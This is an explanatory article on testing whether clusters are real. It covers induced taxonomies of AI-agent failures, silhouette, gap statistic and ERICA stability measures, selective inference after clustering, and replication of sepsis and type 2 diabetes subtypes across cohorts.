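Consistency is the easiest to establish, but it does not guarantee either of the others. Annotators could agree perfectly on which traces contain the word "timeout", even if many of the agents in those traces recovered and finished their tasks. In the TRAIL test, pairs of models had a kappa of 0.59 to 0.79 on the specific categories after discussion, but each model's agreement with the experts was only 0.30 to 0.33.

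The evidence for recognition is good for broad areas of failure but weak for specific codes. A language model matched 28 of the 29 induced codes to a TRAIL category, which suggests that they describe familiar kinds of failure. Many of the codes are narrower than the category they match. For example, TRAIL's "incorrect problem identification" covers separate codes for confusing two entities and for using the wrong date. These could be useful subtypes, but the experts' labels don't distinguish them, so the comparison cannot show whether the divisions are right.

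The same match is evidence against the claim that experts had missed these failures, since at most one of the 29 codes lacked a clear counterpart. As in the Cisco study, agreement with existing labels also doesn't measure whether the method found anything new. Agents that use the induced codes improve, but this doesn't show that experts had missed the failures, because reminding an agent of a familiar mistake can help too.

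A code can also be missing from a general list without being new to specialists. MAST has no entry for choosing the wrong type of algorithm, but any programming teacher would recognize the mistake. To support a claim of discovery, researchers would need to show independent experts the original traces, ask whether the failure was real, and check whether any existing category covered it.

### Why expert lists differ

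Expert lists are an uncertain standard because experts divide failures in different ways. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers and groups the more than sixty named categories of error it finds into six clusters, covering tool use, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and the validity of benchmarks.

Albayaydh and colleagues argue that similar distinctions in several separate studies are better evidence for a taxonomy than agreement within one team. This is reasonable, since teams that study different systems are less likely to share quirks. But they decided themselves which categories were similar, and some of their matches are loose. For example, they link MAST's three categories to their clusters on coordination and benchmark validity, although an agent that fails to check its own answer has a different problem from a benchmark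 that accepts wrong answers.

Albayaydh and colleagues acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries differently. MAST's own boundaries changed, from 18 failure modes in four categories in an earlier version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, to 14 in three. Cemri and colleagues say they "induce" taxonomies rather than "infer" them because they do not believe a single true list exists. An induced taxonomy that differs from an expert one may therefore be wrong, or it may divide the same failures in another defensible way.

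## Testing whether clusters are more than an artefact

Since k-means returns clusters whether or not the data have divisions, researchers need other evidence that the groups are real. Suppose 200 measurements all come from one normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0. K-means can still split them into two groups near zero, and an analyst could then call the groups "mild" and "severe".

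### Finding divisions and making them

Whether the cut at zero is a mistake depends on its purpose. Hennig (2015), in *Clustering strategy and method selection*, distinguishes realist aims from constructive ones. A biologist who clusters plants to find species has a realist aim, because species are supposed to exist whether or not anyone looks for them. A company that divides its customers into market segments usually has a constructive aim. It wants groups it can address separately, which it can use even if customers vary smoothly from one segment to the next.

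To support a realist claim, researchers have to say how a real division would appear in their data, for example as a gap between dense regions, and then show that it does. This requires knowledge of the subject. In *What are the true clusters?*, Hennig (2018) gives the example of an attitude survey in which men and women answer alike. The two categories are real, but clustering the answers would not find them. The same data can also contain several real groupings. Social classes, for example, look different depending on whether a researcher measures ownership, education or occupation.

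The evidence for a constructive claim is that the groups are useful for their intended purpose. If an engineer wants to assign one repair to each group of failures, the failures in a group must be similar enough for one repair to work, but there need not be a gap between groups. Hennig notes that even stability matters little in some applications where people cluster data only to organise them. K-means suits many constructive aims because it keeps large distances within clusters rare, although it gives little weight to gaps between clusters.

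Tamkin and colleagues describe Clio's clusters as neighbourhoods in a continuum, which is a constructive claim. Cemri and colleagues take a similar view of AdaMAST and deny that a single true taxonomy exists. A statement that an agent has 204 distinct failure modes is realist, as are most claims about medical subtypes. The boundary between constructive and realist aims isn't sharp, because researchers' choices influence what counts as real. But a grouping that helps engineers sort their work may still be poor evidence that the failures have separate causes.

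### The silhouette

The silhouette, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987, measures how well each item fits its cluster. For item i,

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)),

where a(i) is the item's average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b(i) is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means that the item is much closer to its own cluster, and a negative value means that it is closer to another.

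The k-means example grouped six failures as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Failure 3 has an average distance of 3.16 to failures 1 and 2 but 3.11 to the other cluster, so its silhouette is −0.02. The other five failures have silhouettes between 0.58 and 0.80. The silhouette therefore identifies failure 3 as the doubtful member, as resampling the same six failures did.

The average over all six is 0.56, which is not good evidence for two groups. A large sample from one normal distribution, cut at zero, has an average silhouette of about 0.55, because most values in each half are closer to their own half than to the other. The silhouette can compare two ways of dividing the same data, but a fairly high average does not show that the data have a gap.

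### The gap statistic

To judge whether clusters are tighter than chance would produce, analysts need to know how tight they would be in data without groups. The gap statistic, which Robert Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2001, makes this comparison:

Gap(K) = E_ref[log W_K] − log W_K.

W_K is the sum of squared distances from the items to the centres of their K clusters. The first term is the average of log W_K over artificial reference datasets without clusters, often drawn evenly from the range of the real data. The procedure chooses the smallest K for which

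Gap(K) ≥ Gap(K + 1) − s_(K+1),

where s_(K+1) allows for random variation between the reference datasets.

For the 200 normal draws, cutting at zero reduces W from about 200 to about 73, a factor of 2.8. Cutting evenly spread values in half reduces W more, by a factor of 4. The logarithm of W therefore falls by 1.0 in the data and by 1.4 in the reference, so Gap(2) is about 0.4 lower than Gap(1) and the procedure correctly reports one cluster.

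The test result depends on the reference model used for comparison. Hennig warns that simple models, such as a uniform or normal distribution, may fit poorly even when the data have no meaningful clusters. Outliers, skewed values or measurements that depend on their neighbours in time can all make real data differ from the reference model. A significant result also applies to the dataset as a whole, so it does not confirm every cluster in it.

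The gap statistic can also miss real groups. Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, simulated datasets of 30 points from three equally separated groups. Using the gap statistic, they often found only one cluster, even when the groups were far apart.

### Stability without gaps

A stability check is the most widely applicable test, because it only requires rerunning the clustering on altered data. Consensus clustering is one version. A grouping that changes whenever a few cases are left out is a weak basis for further work.

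But a grouping can be stable even when no gaps separate the clusters. Hennig gives the example of points spread evenly over a rectangle twice as long as it is wide. K-means with two clusters splits the rectangle across the middle of its long side in nearly every sample.

If points are spread evenly over a rectangle with sides 2 and 1, their average squared distance from its centre is 0.42. Cutting the rectangle in half across its long side reduces this to 0.17, measured to the centre of each half, while cutting it the other way reduces it only to 0.35. The first cut is so much better that small changes in the data can't alter the choice. On an evenly filled square, both cuts would be equally good, and k-means could switch between them from one sample to the next. The stability therefore comes from the shape of the region.

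AI logs could easily have such a long axis. If agent runs vary smoothly from 5 steps to 300 and the features reflect length, k-means will repeatedly split the failures into "short" and "long". Severity could have the same effect in medical records. A histogram of the items along the line between two cluster centres would help test this, because a real division should produce a dip in the middle.

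### How ERICA measures replicability

A recent method measures stability for single items, for clusters and for the whole dataset. Sorooshyari, Rivas and Tibshirani (2026), in *ERICA*, test whether items return to the same cluster when they play no part in forming it. Tibshirani also helped develop the gap statistic. The procedure works as follows:

1. Cluster the full dataset into K groups and record their centres as a reference.
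2. Draw a random 80% of the items and cluster them into K groups.
3. Match each new cluster to the reference cluster with the nearest centre.
4. Assign each of the remaining items to one of the new clusters and record the result.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, here 200 times.

On average, each item is left out 40 times. Let A(i, j) be the number of times that item i, when left out, went to cluster j. The item's score is the share of these assignments that went to its most frequent cluster, so an item that went to cluster 1 in 36 of 40 cases and to cluster 2 in the other 4 scores 0.9. For cluster k, with n_k items that went there most often, the average score is

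CRI(k) = (1/n_k) Σᵢ [maxⱼ A(i, j) / Σⱼ A(i, j)].

The ERICA statistic is the average of these values over the K clusters:

ERICA = (1/K) Σₖ CRI(k).

Every cluster has equal weight, so one small, unstable cluster can noticeably lower the result. The counts also show where unstable items go, so an analyst can see which clusters lie close together.

A perfectly stable clustering scores 1. Sorooshyari and colleagues use 1/K as the baseline for data without structure, assuming that items would spread evenly over the K clusters. With two clusters, the baseline is 0.5, but random assignment would score slightly higher, about 0.56 for an item left out 40 times, because the formula always takes the more frequent cluster.

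A more important problem is that assignment can be consistent even when the data have no groups. For the 200 normal draws, different subsets of 160 would give nearly the same cut, and only values very close to it would change sides. The ERICA statistic for two clusters would be roughly 0.98. A score far above 1/K therefore rules out random assignment, but it can't distinguish data with a gap between groups from data spread continuously along a long axis.

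### ERICA on synthetic data

Sorooshyari and colleagues tested ERICA on 15 kinds of synthetic dataset, each with four groups of equal expected size. The group averages were 1, 4, 7 and 10 in every feature. Some datasets had 10,000 items and up to 400 features, while others had 100 or 200 items and 1,000 features. The researchers also varied the noise and the correlation between features.

The evaluation of ERICA used k-means and two forms of hierarchical clustering. Ward's method merges the two clusters whose union least increases the within-cluster sum of squares, and single linkage merges the two clusters with the closest pair of members. ERICA selected the correct number of clusters, four, in 40 of the 45 combinations of dataset and method. Single linkage accounted for four of the five errors, selecting five or six clusters in noisy or correlated data. The other error occurred with k-means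 on 100 noisy items, where ERICA selected two clusters with a nearly perfect statistic of 0.992.

The reason is visible in the results for k-means on 10,000 items with 100 uncorrelated features:

| Number of clusters | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERICA statistic | 1.000 | 0.816 | 0.994 | 0.866 | 0.696 |

Two clusters are even more stable than the true four, because k-means can merge the groups in pairs the same way every time. With three clusters, it merges only one pair, and which pair can vary between subsets. Choosing the number of clusters with the highest statistic would therefore miss real groups.

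Sorooshyari and colleagues avoid this by starting at two clusters and moving to a larger number whenever its statistic is at least as high as that of the number just below it, excluding any number that leaves a cluster empty. Here the statistic falls from two clusters to three, rises at four and then falls again, so they choose four. But because the search starts at two, the result can never be a single group.

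Every synthetic dataset had more than one group, so the tests do not measure how often ERICA gives a high score to structureless data. The tests were also easier than they may seem, because the groups have almost no overlap when an algorithm uses all 100 features together. Across those features, neighbouring centres are 30 standard deviations apart in the basic datasets and about 9.5 in the noisy ones. The researchers describe the groups as overlapping, which is true of any single feature.

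### ERICA on breast cancer data

The results on real tumours were much less consistent. Earlier clustering studies had established four molecular subtypes of breast cancer from gene activity. Sorooshyari and colleagues applied ERICA to three collections of tumours, using measurements of 22,283 genes and allowing two to eight clusters. Each table cell gives the selected number of clusters, followed by the ERICA statistic.

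| Dataset | K-means | Ward | Single linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainz | 2 (0.752) | 6 (0.643) | 2 (0.912) |
| Transbig | 2 (0.877) | 7 (0.595) | 7 (0.680) |
| VDX | 5 (0.539) | 2 (0.871) | 6 (0.687) |

No combination produced four clusters. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only three genes, the number of clusters ranged from three to eight, but again was never four. With k-means set to four clusters on the VDX data, tumours in the most stable cluster returned to it only 49% of the time on average, and those in the least stable 39%, compared with a baseline of 25%.

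Sorooshyari and colleagues suggest that a cautious reader could accept two subtypes, and a more exploratory reader six or seven. The case for six or seven is weak because their selection procedure accepts a larger number after even a tiny rise in the statistic, and because the three methods often disagreed.

The results show that these clustering methods, applied to all 22,283 genes, do not reliably reproduce the four known subtypes. A single run of k-means with four clusters would not have revealed this. The results don't refute the subtypes, however. Most of the genes may be unrelated to them, and a previous analysis found four groups using a set of 50 genes. ERICA's matching step can also introduce errors, because it matches each new cluster to the nearest reference centre even if another cluster is already matched to it.

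### Double dipping

Researchers often support their clusters with a significance test showing that the groups differ in the variables used to form them. This practice, called double dipping, uses the same data to choose the groups and to test them.

The 200 normal draws show how badly it can mislead. After the cut at zero, each half has about 100 values. The averages are about −0.8 and 0.8, so they are 1.6 standard deviations of the original data apart. Within each half, the standard deviation is only 0.6. The t statistic divides the difference between the averages by its standard error:

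t = 1.6 / (0.6 × √(1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 19.

A t-value beyond about 2 normally counts as significant, and a t-value of 19 corresponds to a p-value of practically zero, even though there is really only one group. The t-test calculates how often two groups chosen without looking at the data values would differ by this much. Here the data values determined the groups, so a large difference was certain.

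Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022), in *Post-clustering difference testing*, demonstrated the problem by clustering 200 draws from a normal distribution with Ward's method and comparing the clusters with a t-test. Over 2,000 simulations, the p-values were far too small. A valid test would have produced p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Double dipping can also lead to a wrong description of how real groups differ. In *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, Chen and Gao (2023) simulated two true groups that differed in only two of ten features, with all the features correlated at 0.4. K-means separated the groups imperfectly, and ordinary tests then produced many false positives for features that had the same average in both groups. An engineer who ran such tests on failure clusters could end up fixing something unrelated to the difference between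 them.

### Why separate data do not solve it

Gao, Bien and Witten (2022) show in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* that clustering one half of the data and testing on the other half doesn't make the test valid. The items in the second half have no cluster labels, so the analyst must assign them to the clusters from the first half, and this assignment depends on the same values that the test will compare.

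Suppose the analyst uses 100 of the normal draws to find a cut, which falls near zero, and then applies it to the other 100. About 50 values fall on each side. The two groups' averages are again 1.6 apart, because the cut has sorted the new values too. The t statistic falls to about 13, but only because the sample is half as large. Gao and colleagues found extremely inflated error rates in simulations with hierarchical clustering, and Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, found the same with k-means.

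Separate data are still useful for checking whether a similar grouping appears again, or whether the groups differ on a variable that wasn't used to assign them. Even with separate data, it is not valid to test whether the groups differ on the values used to sort them.

### Conditioning on the clustering

Selective inference corrects the test by taking into account how the analyst chose the groups. An ordinary p-value compares the observed difference with all the differences that could arise by chance. Gao and colleagues compare it only with differences in datasets that would have led to the same two clusters:

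p = P(D ≥ d | the algorithm returns the same two clusters),

where d is the observed distance between the cluster averages, and D is the distance in a hypothetical dataset where the true averages are equal. To make the calculation possible, they also hold fixed the direction of the difference and all the variation unrelated to it. The only thing that changes is how far apart the two clusters are.

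The method is like sliding the clusters together or apart and rerunning the algorithm each time. In an example from the paper, the observed distance between clusters was 4, and the algorithm returned the same clusters at every distance of 2.8 or more. The test then calculates the probability that the distance is at least 4, given that it is at least 2.8.

In the normal example, suppose the values closest to the cut are 0.006 below zero and 0.006 above it. The halves can slide together by only 0.012 before a value crosses the cut and the groups change. The relevant distances therefore start at 1.588, just below the observed 1.6. With a known standard deviation of 1 and 100 values in each half, the standard error is 0.14, and

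p = P(D ≥ 1.6) / P(D ≥ 1.588) ≈ 0.38.

Both probabilities are tiny, but their ratio is not, so the difference that gave a t statistic of 19 is unremarkable once the test allows for the cut. If there had been a wide gap around zero, the halves could have been much closer together without changing the clusters, and the p-value would have been tiny.

Chen and Witten extended the method to k-means. Their test conditions on the final clusters and on every provisional assignment k-means makes before reaching them. The extra conditions make the calculation practical, but they can reduce the test's power to detect real differences. Hivert and colleagues describe another loss of power when a third cluster lies between the two under test. The two can't then be moved together without disturbing the one in the middle, even if they are well separated. They instead test neighbouring pairs and combine the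 results.

The original test assumes that the observations are independent and normally distributed, with the same known amount of noise in every feature. Its model allows each item to have its own true average, and the test checks only whether the two clusters' true averages are equal. If patients vary continuously in severity and the measurements have little noise, the true averages of the "mild" and "severe" halves differ, so a significant result would be correct even though no gap separates the halves.

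Hivert and colleagues also propose a more direct test for gaps, which checks whether a variable has more than one peak across two clusters. Two separated groups should produce two peaks with a valley between them, whereas a single normal distribution has one peak however an analyst divides it. This test comes closest to providing the evidence usually required for a realist claim, but it examines one variable at a time and could miss groups that separate only on several variables combined.

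### What randomisation adds

The usual selective tests require an exact description of the set of datasets that would produce the observed clusters. For some forms of hierarchical clustering, nobody has a formula for this set, so researchers have to approximate the p-value by simulation. The method of Wu and colleagues, first released in December 2025, avoids this problem by making the clustering slightly random.

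Ordinary hierarchical clustering always merges the closest pair of clusters. The randomised version chooses pair M with probability

P(M) = exp(−d(M)/τ) / Σ exp(−d(M′)/τ),

where d(M) is the distance between the two clusters, the sum covers all pairs available at that step, and τ sets the amount of randomness. Wu and colleagues mostly set τ to a tenth of the average distance between the available pairs. If that average is 5, τ is 0.5, and a pair at distance 1 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to merge as a pair at distance 2.

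Since these probabilities are known, the researchers can calculate how likely any hypothetical dataset would be to produce the observed merges. They weight each dataset by this likelihood, whereas the earlier tests only include or exclude it. The p-value then comes from a one-dimensional calculation that works for any definition of distance between clusters and doesn't require knowing the noise level in advance. In simulations with two true groups, the randomised test detected real differences more often than two earlier selective tests, except when the differences were small and the clustering used single linkage.

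Wu and colleagues also use the p-values to choose the number of clusters. They test the merges in order and stop at the first one that the data contradict. In 2,000 datasets of 30 points with no groups, this found more than one cluster less than 1% of the time, compared with 61% when using ordinary p-values. Their procedure can therefore report a single cluster, which ERICA's can't.

The procedure's guarantee covers only the risk of finding too many clusters, and only if the random merges have not already mixed the true groups. The procedure most often chose two clusters when applied to bill and flipper lengths from 107 female penguins of three species. In the researchers' settings, it also accepts a merge without testing if the smaller cluster contains at most 10% of the items, so a failure mode behind 5% of an agent's failures could never stop the merging. More randomness also makes the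 clusters worse, and their quality dropped suddenly when τ reached a quarter of the average distance.

### Which tests carry over to text embeddings

An analyst can calculate silhouettes and the ERICA statistic for text embeddings without assuming that the embeddings follow a particular distribution. Both measures are most useful for finding weak clusters. If the failures in a cluster scatter across clusters whenever they are left out, the cluster isn't ready for an engineer to act on. A high score is less informative, because topic, writing style and run length can all produce stable clusters of failures with unrelated causes.

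Repeated runs can also make clusters look more stable than they are. ProbeAgent's collection, for example, probably contains many near-copies of the same failure. If ERICA leaves out one copy and keeps the others, that copy will almost certainly be assigned to their cluster. Analysts should therefore leave out all runs of a task together, along with any tests derived from that task.

The gap statistic needs a different reference distribution for embeddings. Values drawn uniformly and independently for each of Clio's 768 dimensions would not resemble the embeddings of real sentences, whose dimensions are correlated, so almost any collection of texts might appear to have clusters. A normal distribution with the same means and covariance as the embeddings would preserve the directions in which they vary most, so that this variation no longer counted as evidence of clusters. Even this reference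 would lack ordinary differences in topic, so a significant result would show that the texts form clusters, but not that the clusters are failure modes.

Embeddings fit the assumptions of selective inference poorly. Many embedding models scale every embedding to the same length, which is incompatible with independent normal noise in every dimension. Runs of the same task also aren't independent of each other. Chen and Gao allow for correlated features, but their test treats the variances and correlations as known. An embedding with 768 dimensions has 295,296 of these values, far too many to estimate well from the 1,244 failures in ProbeAgent's larger collection. A p-value calculated despite these problems could look precise but be badly wrong.

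These tests are better suited to a few numerical measurements from each run, such as the number of tool calls, the time to the first error and the share of repeated steps. With a suitable transformation, these might be close enough to normally distributed. Before relying on a test, an analyst could simulate datasets that have no clusters but similar skew and correlations, and check whether the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

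### A null comparison for groups made by a language model

A language model that sorts failure explanations into categories, as in the method of Gupta and colleagues, may produce no distances, centres or sums of squares to test. Rerunning the model on subsets of the explanations, or with the explanations in a different order, can still measure stability. But the model may return the same categories every time because it learned them in training, regardless of what the logs contain.

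A null comparison would show what the model does with explanations that have no genuine groups. An analyst could create such explanations by shuffling their parts, though this is a proposal and not an established test. With ProbeAgent's four-part explanations, the analyst could keep all the actions in place and randomly swap the triggers, stages and corrections between failures. Each part would keep its vocabulary and frequencies, but the parts of an explanation would no longer come from the same failure.

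The analyst would then run the whole grouping procedure on both the real and the shuffled explanations, with the same prompts and settings. The score, chosen beforehand, could be the accuracy with which a separate model assigns withheld explanations to the finished categories. With B shuffled collections, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled collections that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

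With 19 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, so a test at that level would require 20 complete runs of the grouping procedure, one on the real collection and 19 on shuffled ones. If the shuffled collections produced equally tidy categories, the tidiness of the real taxonomy would not be evidence that actions, triggers and corrections occur together in distinct patterns.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Careless shuffling would create nonsense, such as a missing file whose correction is to convert the units, and a model might score worse only because the text makes no sense. Exchanging parts only between failures on similar tasks would reduce this problem. Shuffling would also preserve any group that depends on a single part, such as a category distinguished only by a missing file.

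A second proposed comparison uses random groups. The analyst would create groups of the same sizes as the real ones, fill them with randomly chosen failures, and ask the model to describe each group. People who had not seen the grouping would judge which withheld failures fit each description. A language model can usually find something that a few random failures have in common, so descriptions of real groups should have to do clearly better than descriptions of random ones.

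## Checking subtypes on new data and against simpler scores

Consensus clustering and ERICA resample one dataset to approximate new data, so every subset comes from the same hospitals or agents. A subtype that reflects a disease should also appear in patients from other hospitals, and a failure mode should also appear in runs outside the original dataset.

Researchers check subtypes on new data in two ways. They can keep the centres of the original clusters and assign each new case to the nearest one, or rerun the whole clustering procedure on the new data and see whether the same groups appear. People call both replication, but only reclustering can reveal that the groups are missing from the new data. Assignment always appears to work because every new case has a nearest original centre.

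Subtypes can seem to replicate at a second hospital even when clustering its patients afresh would group them differently. Suppose the normally distributed values that k-means split at zero into "mild" and "severe" are severity scores from one hospital. A second hospital treats sicker patients, whose scores have a mean of 1 and the same standard deviation of 1. Assigning them to the nearest original centre puts 16% in the mild group and 84% in the severe group. The groups' mean scores are −0.5 and 1.3, and more of the severe patients die, as expected if the subtypes had replicated. But running k-means again on the second hospital's patients splits them at 1, which moves 34% of them from severe to mild. Kappa between the two labellings is only 0.32, and the adjusted Rand index is 0.10. Rescaling each hospital's scores separately would remove this shift, but with many variables, k-means also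 depends on how the measurements vary together, which can differ between hospitals too.

Masoero, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis*, combine the two procedures into one score. They group the new cases once with the rule learned from the old data and once by clustering the new data from scratch:

R = ARI(new cases grouped by the old rule, new cases grouped from scratch).

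Exchanging the old and new datasets can change the score, so researchers should calculate it in both directions.

High stability within each study does not guarantee a high score between studies. Masoero and colleagues simulated two datasets from each of two populations. Both populations had 16 well-separated groups, but in different positions. The scores between datasets were high when they came from the same population and much lower when they came from different ones.

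An overall score can also hide the result for a single group, so Masoero and colleagues calculate a local score for each cluster. In one simulation, two of three groups occurred in both datasets and the third only in the old one. The third group's local score was close to 0.

### The sepsis subtypes in three European cities

The SENECA sepsis subtypes had already passed a test by assignment, in which Seymour and colleagues sorted patients from an older trial into the four groups. In June 2026, Yoon and colleagues published a test by reclustering that used 48,246 hospital encounters from Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo.

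Yoon and colleagues followed SENECA's methods closely, using the same definition of sepsis, the same transformations and consensus k-means with four groups. But the European hospitals recorded neutrophils instead of "bands" (immature white blood cells), and Oslo lacked three of the 29 variables. The researchers also pooled the results from all 11 of their imputed datasets instead of relying on one.

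Every patient received two labels, one from the nearest SENECA centre and one from the site's own clusters. Before calculating kappa, the researchers matched each local cluster to the SENECA subtype it most resembled. The death rates in this table are grouped by SENECA label.

| | Stockholm | Oxford | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 30,865 | 15,575 | 1,806 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
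| Adjusted Rand index | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Died in hospital within 28 days: alpha | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Beta | 13% | 14% | 19% |
| Gamma | 19% | 12% | 18% |
| Delta | 33% | 21% | 44% |

Agreement was better than chance but poor. All three sites had an older group with kidney trouble, much like beta, and a group with liver damage. None had a group that clearly matched gamma, the subtype with more inflammation. Oxford and Stockholm instead had a younger group with low blood cell counts, and Oslo had a younger group with reduced consciousness.

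A difference in death rates does not validate the subtypes or show that they replicated. In Stockholm, delta patients died more than six times as often as alpha patients. But the 29 variables include blood pressure, lactate and several measures of organ function, so almost any division based on them will separate patients with different chances of dying. Yoon and colleagues point out that clustering can be expected to produce such differences.

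The three sites did not agree closely with one another either. Grouping Stockholm's patients by Oxford's cluster centres gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.57 with Stockholm's own clusters, compared with 0.32 for Oslo's centres and 0.30 for SENECA's. All four sets of centres gave the same label to only 41% of these patients. Oslo's small sample may explain its low score, but SENECA also scored low despite having more patients than Oxford. Stockholm's closer agreement with Oxford suggests that differences in patients or hospital practice contributed to the failure, as well as any instability in k-means.

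Yoon and colleagues offer several explanations but cannot choose between them. The clusters may be unstable despite the resampling, or routine measurements may not separate the real subtypes. Patients may also reach hospital at different stages of sepsis and wait for different lengths of time, so six hours of data would capture different phases of the illness. Missing data are another possible cause, since both studies had to impute many values. The SENECA patients also differed in some respects. Their average score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, was 11.4, compared with 14 at all three European sites.

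Yoon and colleagues fixed the number of groups at four to replicate SENECA's method. This makes the comparison direct, but they acknowledge that four may be the wrong number. If sepsis had six subtypes, k-means limited to four clusters would have to merge some of them, and it could merge different ones in different cities. The result is therefore evidence against these four subtypes as general categories, but it does not show that sepsis has no subtypes.

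### Diabetes subtypes that recur more often

The best-known subtypes of type 2 diabetes have a better record. *New approach to optimize therapy in type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes how Ahlqvist and colleagues (2018) derived them from a Swedish cohort of 8,980 people. They first separated people with antibodies that indicate autoimmune diabetes, then used k-means to group the rest by age at diagnosis, body mass index (BMI), HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months), and estimates of insulin secretion and insulin resistance. The four resulting clusters were severe insulin-deficient, severe insulin-resistant, mild obesity-related and mild age-related diabetes.

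*Precision subclassification of type 2 diabetes*, a systematic review, counts 22 studies that identified the same four subtypes. However, in *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine*, Mori, Herder and colleagues (2026) caution that replication studies vary widely in how strictly they test the subtypes. Some assigned people to the Swedish cluster centres, and others reclustered but fixed the number of groups at four. They cite a review of 43 studies by Varghese and colleagues, in which only 18 studies reclustered and let the data determine the number of groups. Seven of those 18 found the four subtypes. The other 11 found different groups or missed some of the original ones, though four of the 18 lacked the insulin estimates.

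In *Replication and cross-validation of type 2 diabetes subtypes based on clinical variables*, Slieker, Donnelly and colleagues (2021) separately clustered three cohorts from the Netherlands, Scotland and Sweden, totalling 15,940 people. The Scottish records lacked fasting glucose, which the insulin estimates require, so they used C-peptide, a by-product of insulin production. They also added HDL cholesterol. The gap statistic pointed to five clusters. Three resembled original subtypes, and the other two together resembled mild age-related diabetes.

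Slieker and colleagues then assigned the people in each cohort to clusters using the other cohorts' cluster centres and checked how many stayed in the same cluster.

| Cluster | Share recovered, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Severe insulin-deficient | 86–97% |
| Mild with high HDL cholesterol | 73–93% |
| Mild obesity-related | 55–93% |
| Mild without extreme features | 41–78% |
| Severe insulin-resistant | 36–92% |

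The insulin-deficient cluster replicated well in every comparison, but the insulin-resistant cluster sometimes lost most of its members. Many of them moved to the mild cluster that has no extreme features, which differs mainly in its lower C-peptide. In the Scottish cohort, C-peptide was measured without fasting, which raises its level and may have contributed to these moves. *Appraisal of Clinical Explanatory Variables in Subtyping of Type 2 Diabetes* found that both severe subtypes were reproducible across cohorts and methods, while the mild ones were less stable because they overlap.

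Clusters with similar profiles can still contain different people. Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019), in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, reclustered patients from the ADOPT drug trial. The new clusters looked so much like the Swedish subtypes that the researchers reused the names. Yet only 58% of the patients were assigned to the same cluster when the researchers used the Swedish cluster centres instead of the new ones.

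Finding the same clusters in new data does not prove that the groups are separate, because k-means can also return the same clusters from a continuous population. Mori and colleagues describe a simulation by Aoki and colleagues, who created virtual patients with no subgroups but with the correlations between measurements found in a real trial. K-means still returned all four subtypes. If blood sugar, weight and age are related in much the same way everywhere, k-means will keep dividing patients at similar points. The trial's patients had cardiovascular disease and had lived with diabetes for almost nine years on average, so the simulation may not represent newly diagnosed patients well.

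### Comparing clusters with simple measures

A subtype could still be useful if it predicted something that could not be predicted from simpler measurements. Dennis and colleagues tested this in the 4,351 ADOPT participants, who had newly diagnosed diabetes and received one of three drugs for up to five years. Lugner, Gudbjörnsdottir and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on 114,231 people from Sweden's national diabetes register in *Comparison between data-driven clusters and models based on clinical features*.

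The two measures of accuracy are R² and concordance. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains. Concordance is the share of pairs of people in which the one with the higher predicted risk has the event sooner, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Outcome | Measure | Clusters | Simple measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in HbA1c after the first year | R² | 0.08 | 0.09 (age at diagnosis) |
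| Chronic kidney disease | Concordance | 0.58 | 0.90 (initial kidney function) |
| HbA1c on metformin | R² | 0.15 | 0.35 (four routine measures) |
| HbA1c on a sulfonylurea | R² | 0.20 | 0.33 (four routine measures) |
| HbA1c on a thiazolidinedione | R² | 0.17 | 0.32 (four routine measures) |
| Death, Swedish register | Concordance | 0.66 | 0.77 (nine routine measures) |
| Heart disease or stroke, Swedish register | Concordance | 0.66 | 0.77 (nine routine measures) |

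The kidney comparison is the least fair test of the clusters. Doctors diagnose this stage of kidney disease when a measure of filtration falls below 60, so someone who starts at 65 is at greater risk than someone who starts at 100. The clustering did not use that measure. ADOPT also excluded people with kidney impairment, who might have made the insulin-resistant subtype stand out.

The comparisons for the three drugs are more informative. The four routine measures were sex, age at diagnosis, BMI and initial HbA1c. The clustering used all of these plus the two insulin estimates, and its groups still explained much less. But knowing the exact initial HbA1c helps considerably in predicting later HbA1c, so Dennis and colleagues also tested which approach was better at choosing a drug.

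For this they used a second trial, RECORD, with 4,447 participants randomly assigned to drugs of the same three classes. They compared people whose assigned drug was predicted to suit them with people whose drug was predicted to be clearly worse. The difference in HbA1c over three years was 3.9 mmol/mol when the predictions came from the simple model and 1.8 when they came from the clusters. The clusters therefore contained some useful information about treatment, but less than the measurements used to define them.

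Lugner and colleagues also found no clear number of clusters in the Swedish register. As they added clusters, the spread within clusters fell smoothly, much as it did in data simulated from a single normal distribution with the same correlations. The average silhouette never exceeded 0.15. Concordance for death was 0.66 with either four or seven clusters. The register had no insulin measurements, so this was not a direct test of the original subtypes, although the four clusters looked broadly similar to them.

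### Why a label loses information

Mori and colleagues give the example of two women with the same age at diagnosis, HbA1c and insulin estimates, but BMIs of 30.0 and 30.5. Based on the Swedish cluster centres, the first has mild age-related diabetes and the second has mild obesity-related diabetes. Predictions based on the clusters would give each woman the average for her group, as if the two differed in an important way. The first woman would also get the same prediction as someone in the middle of the age-related cluster.

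Splitting one normally distributed measurement at its average produces two groups whose labels retain 2/π, or 64%, of its variance. If an outcome rises linearly with the measurement, and the exact value explains 35% of the variation in the outcome, the label can explain only 22%. Labels can lose more information when there are several measurements, because k-means divides people by all of them at once. For example, a boundary based mainly on BMI does little to predict an outcome that depends only on age.

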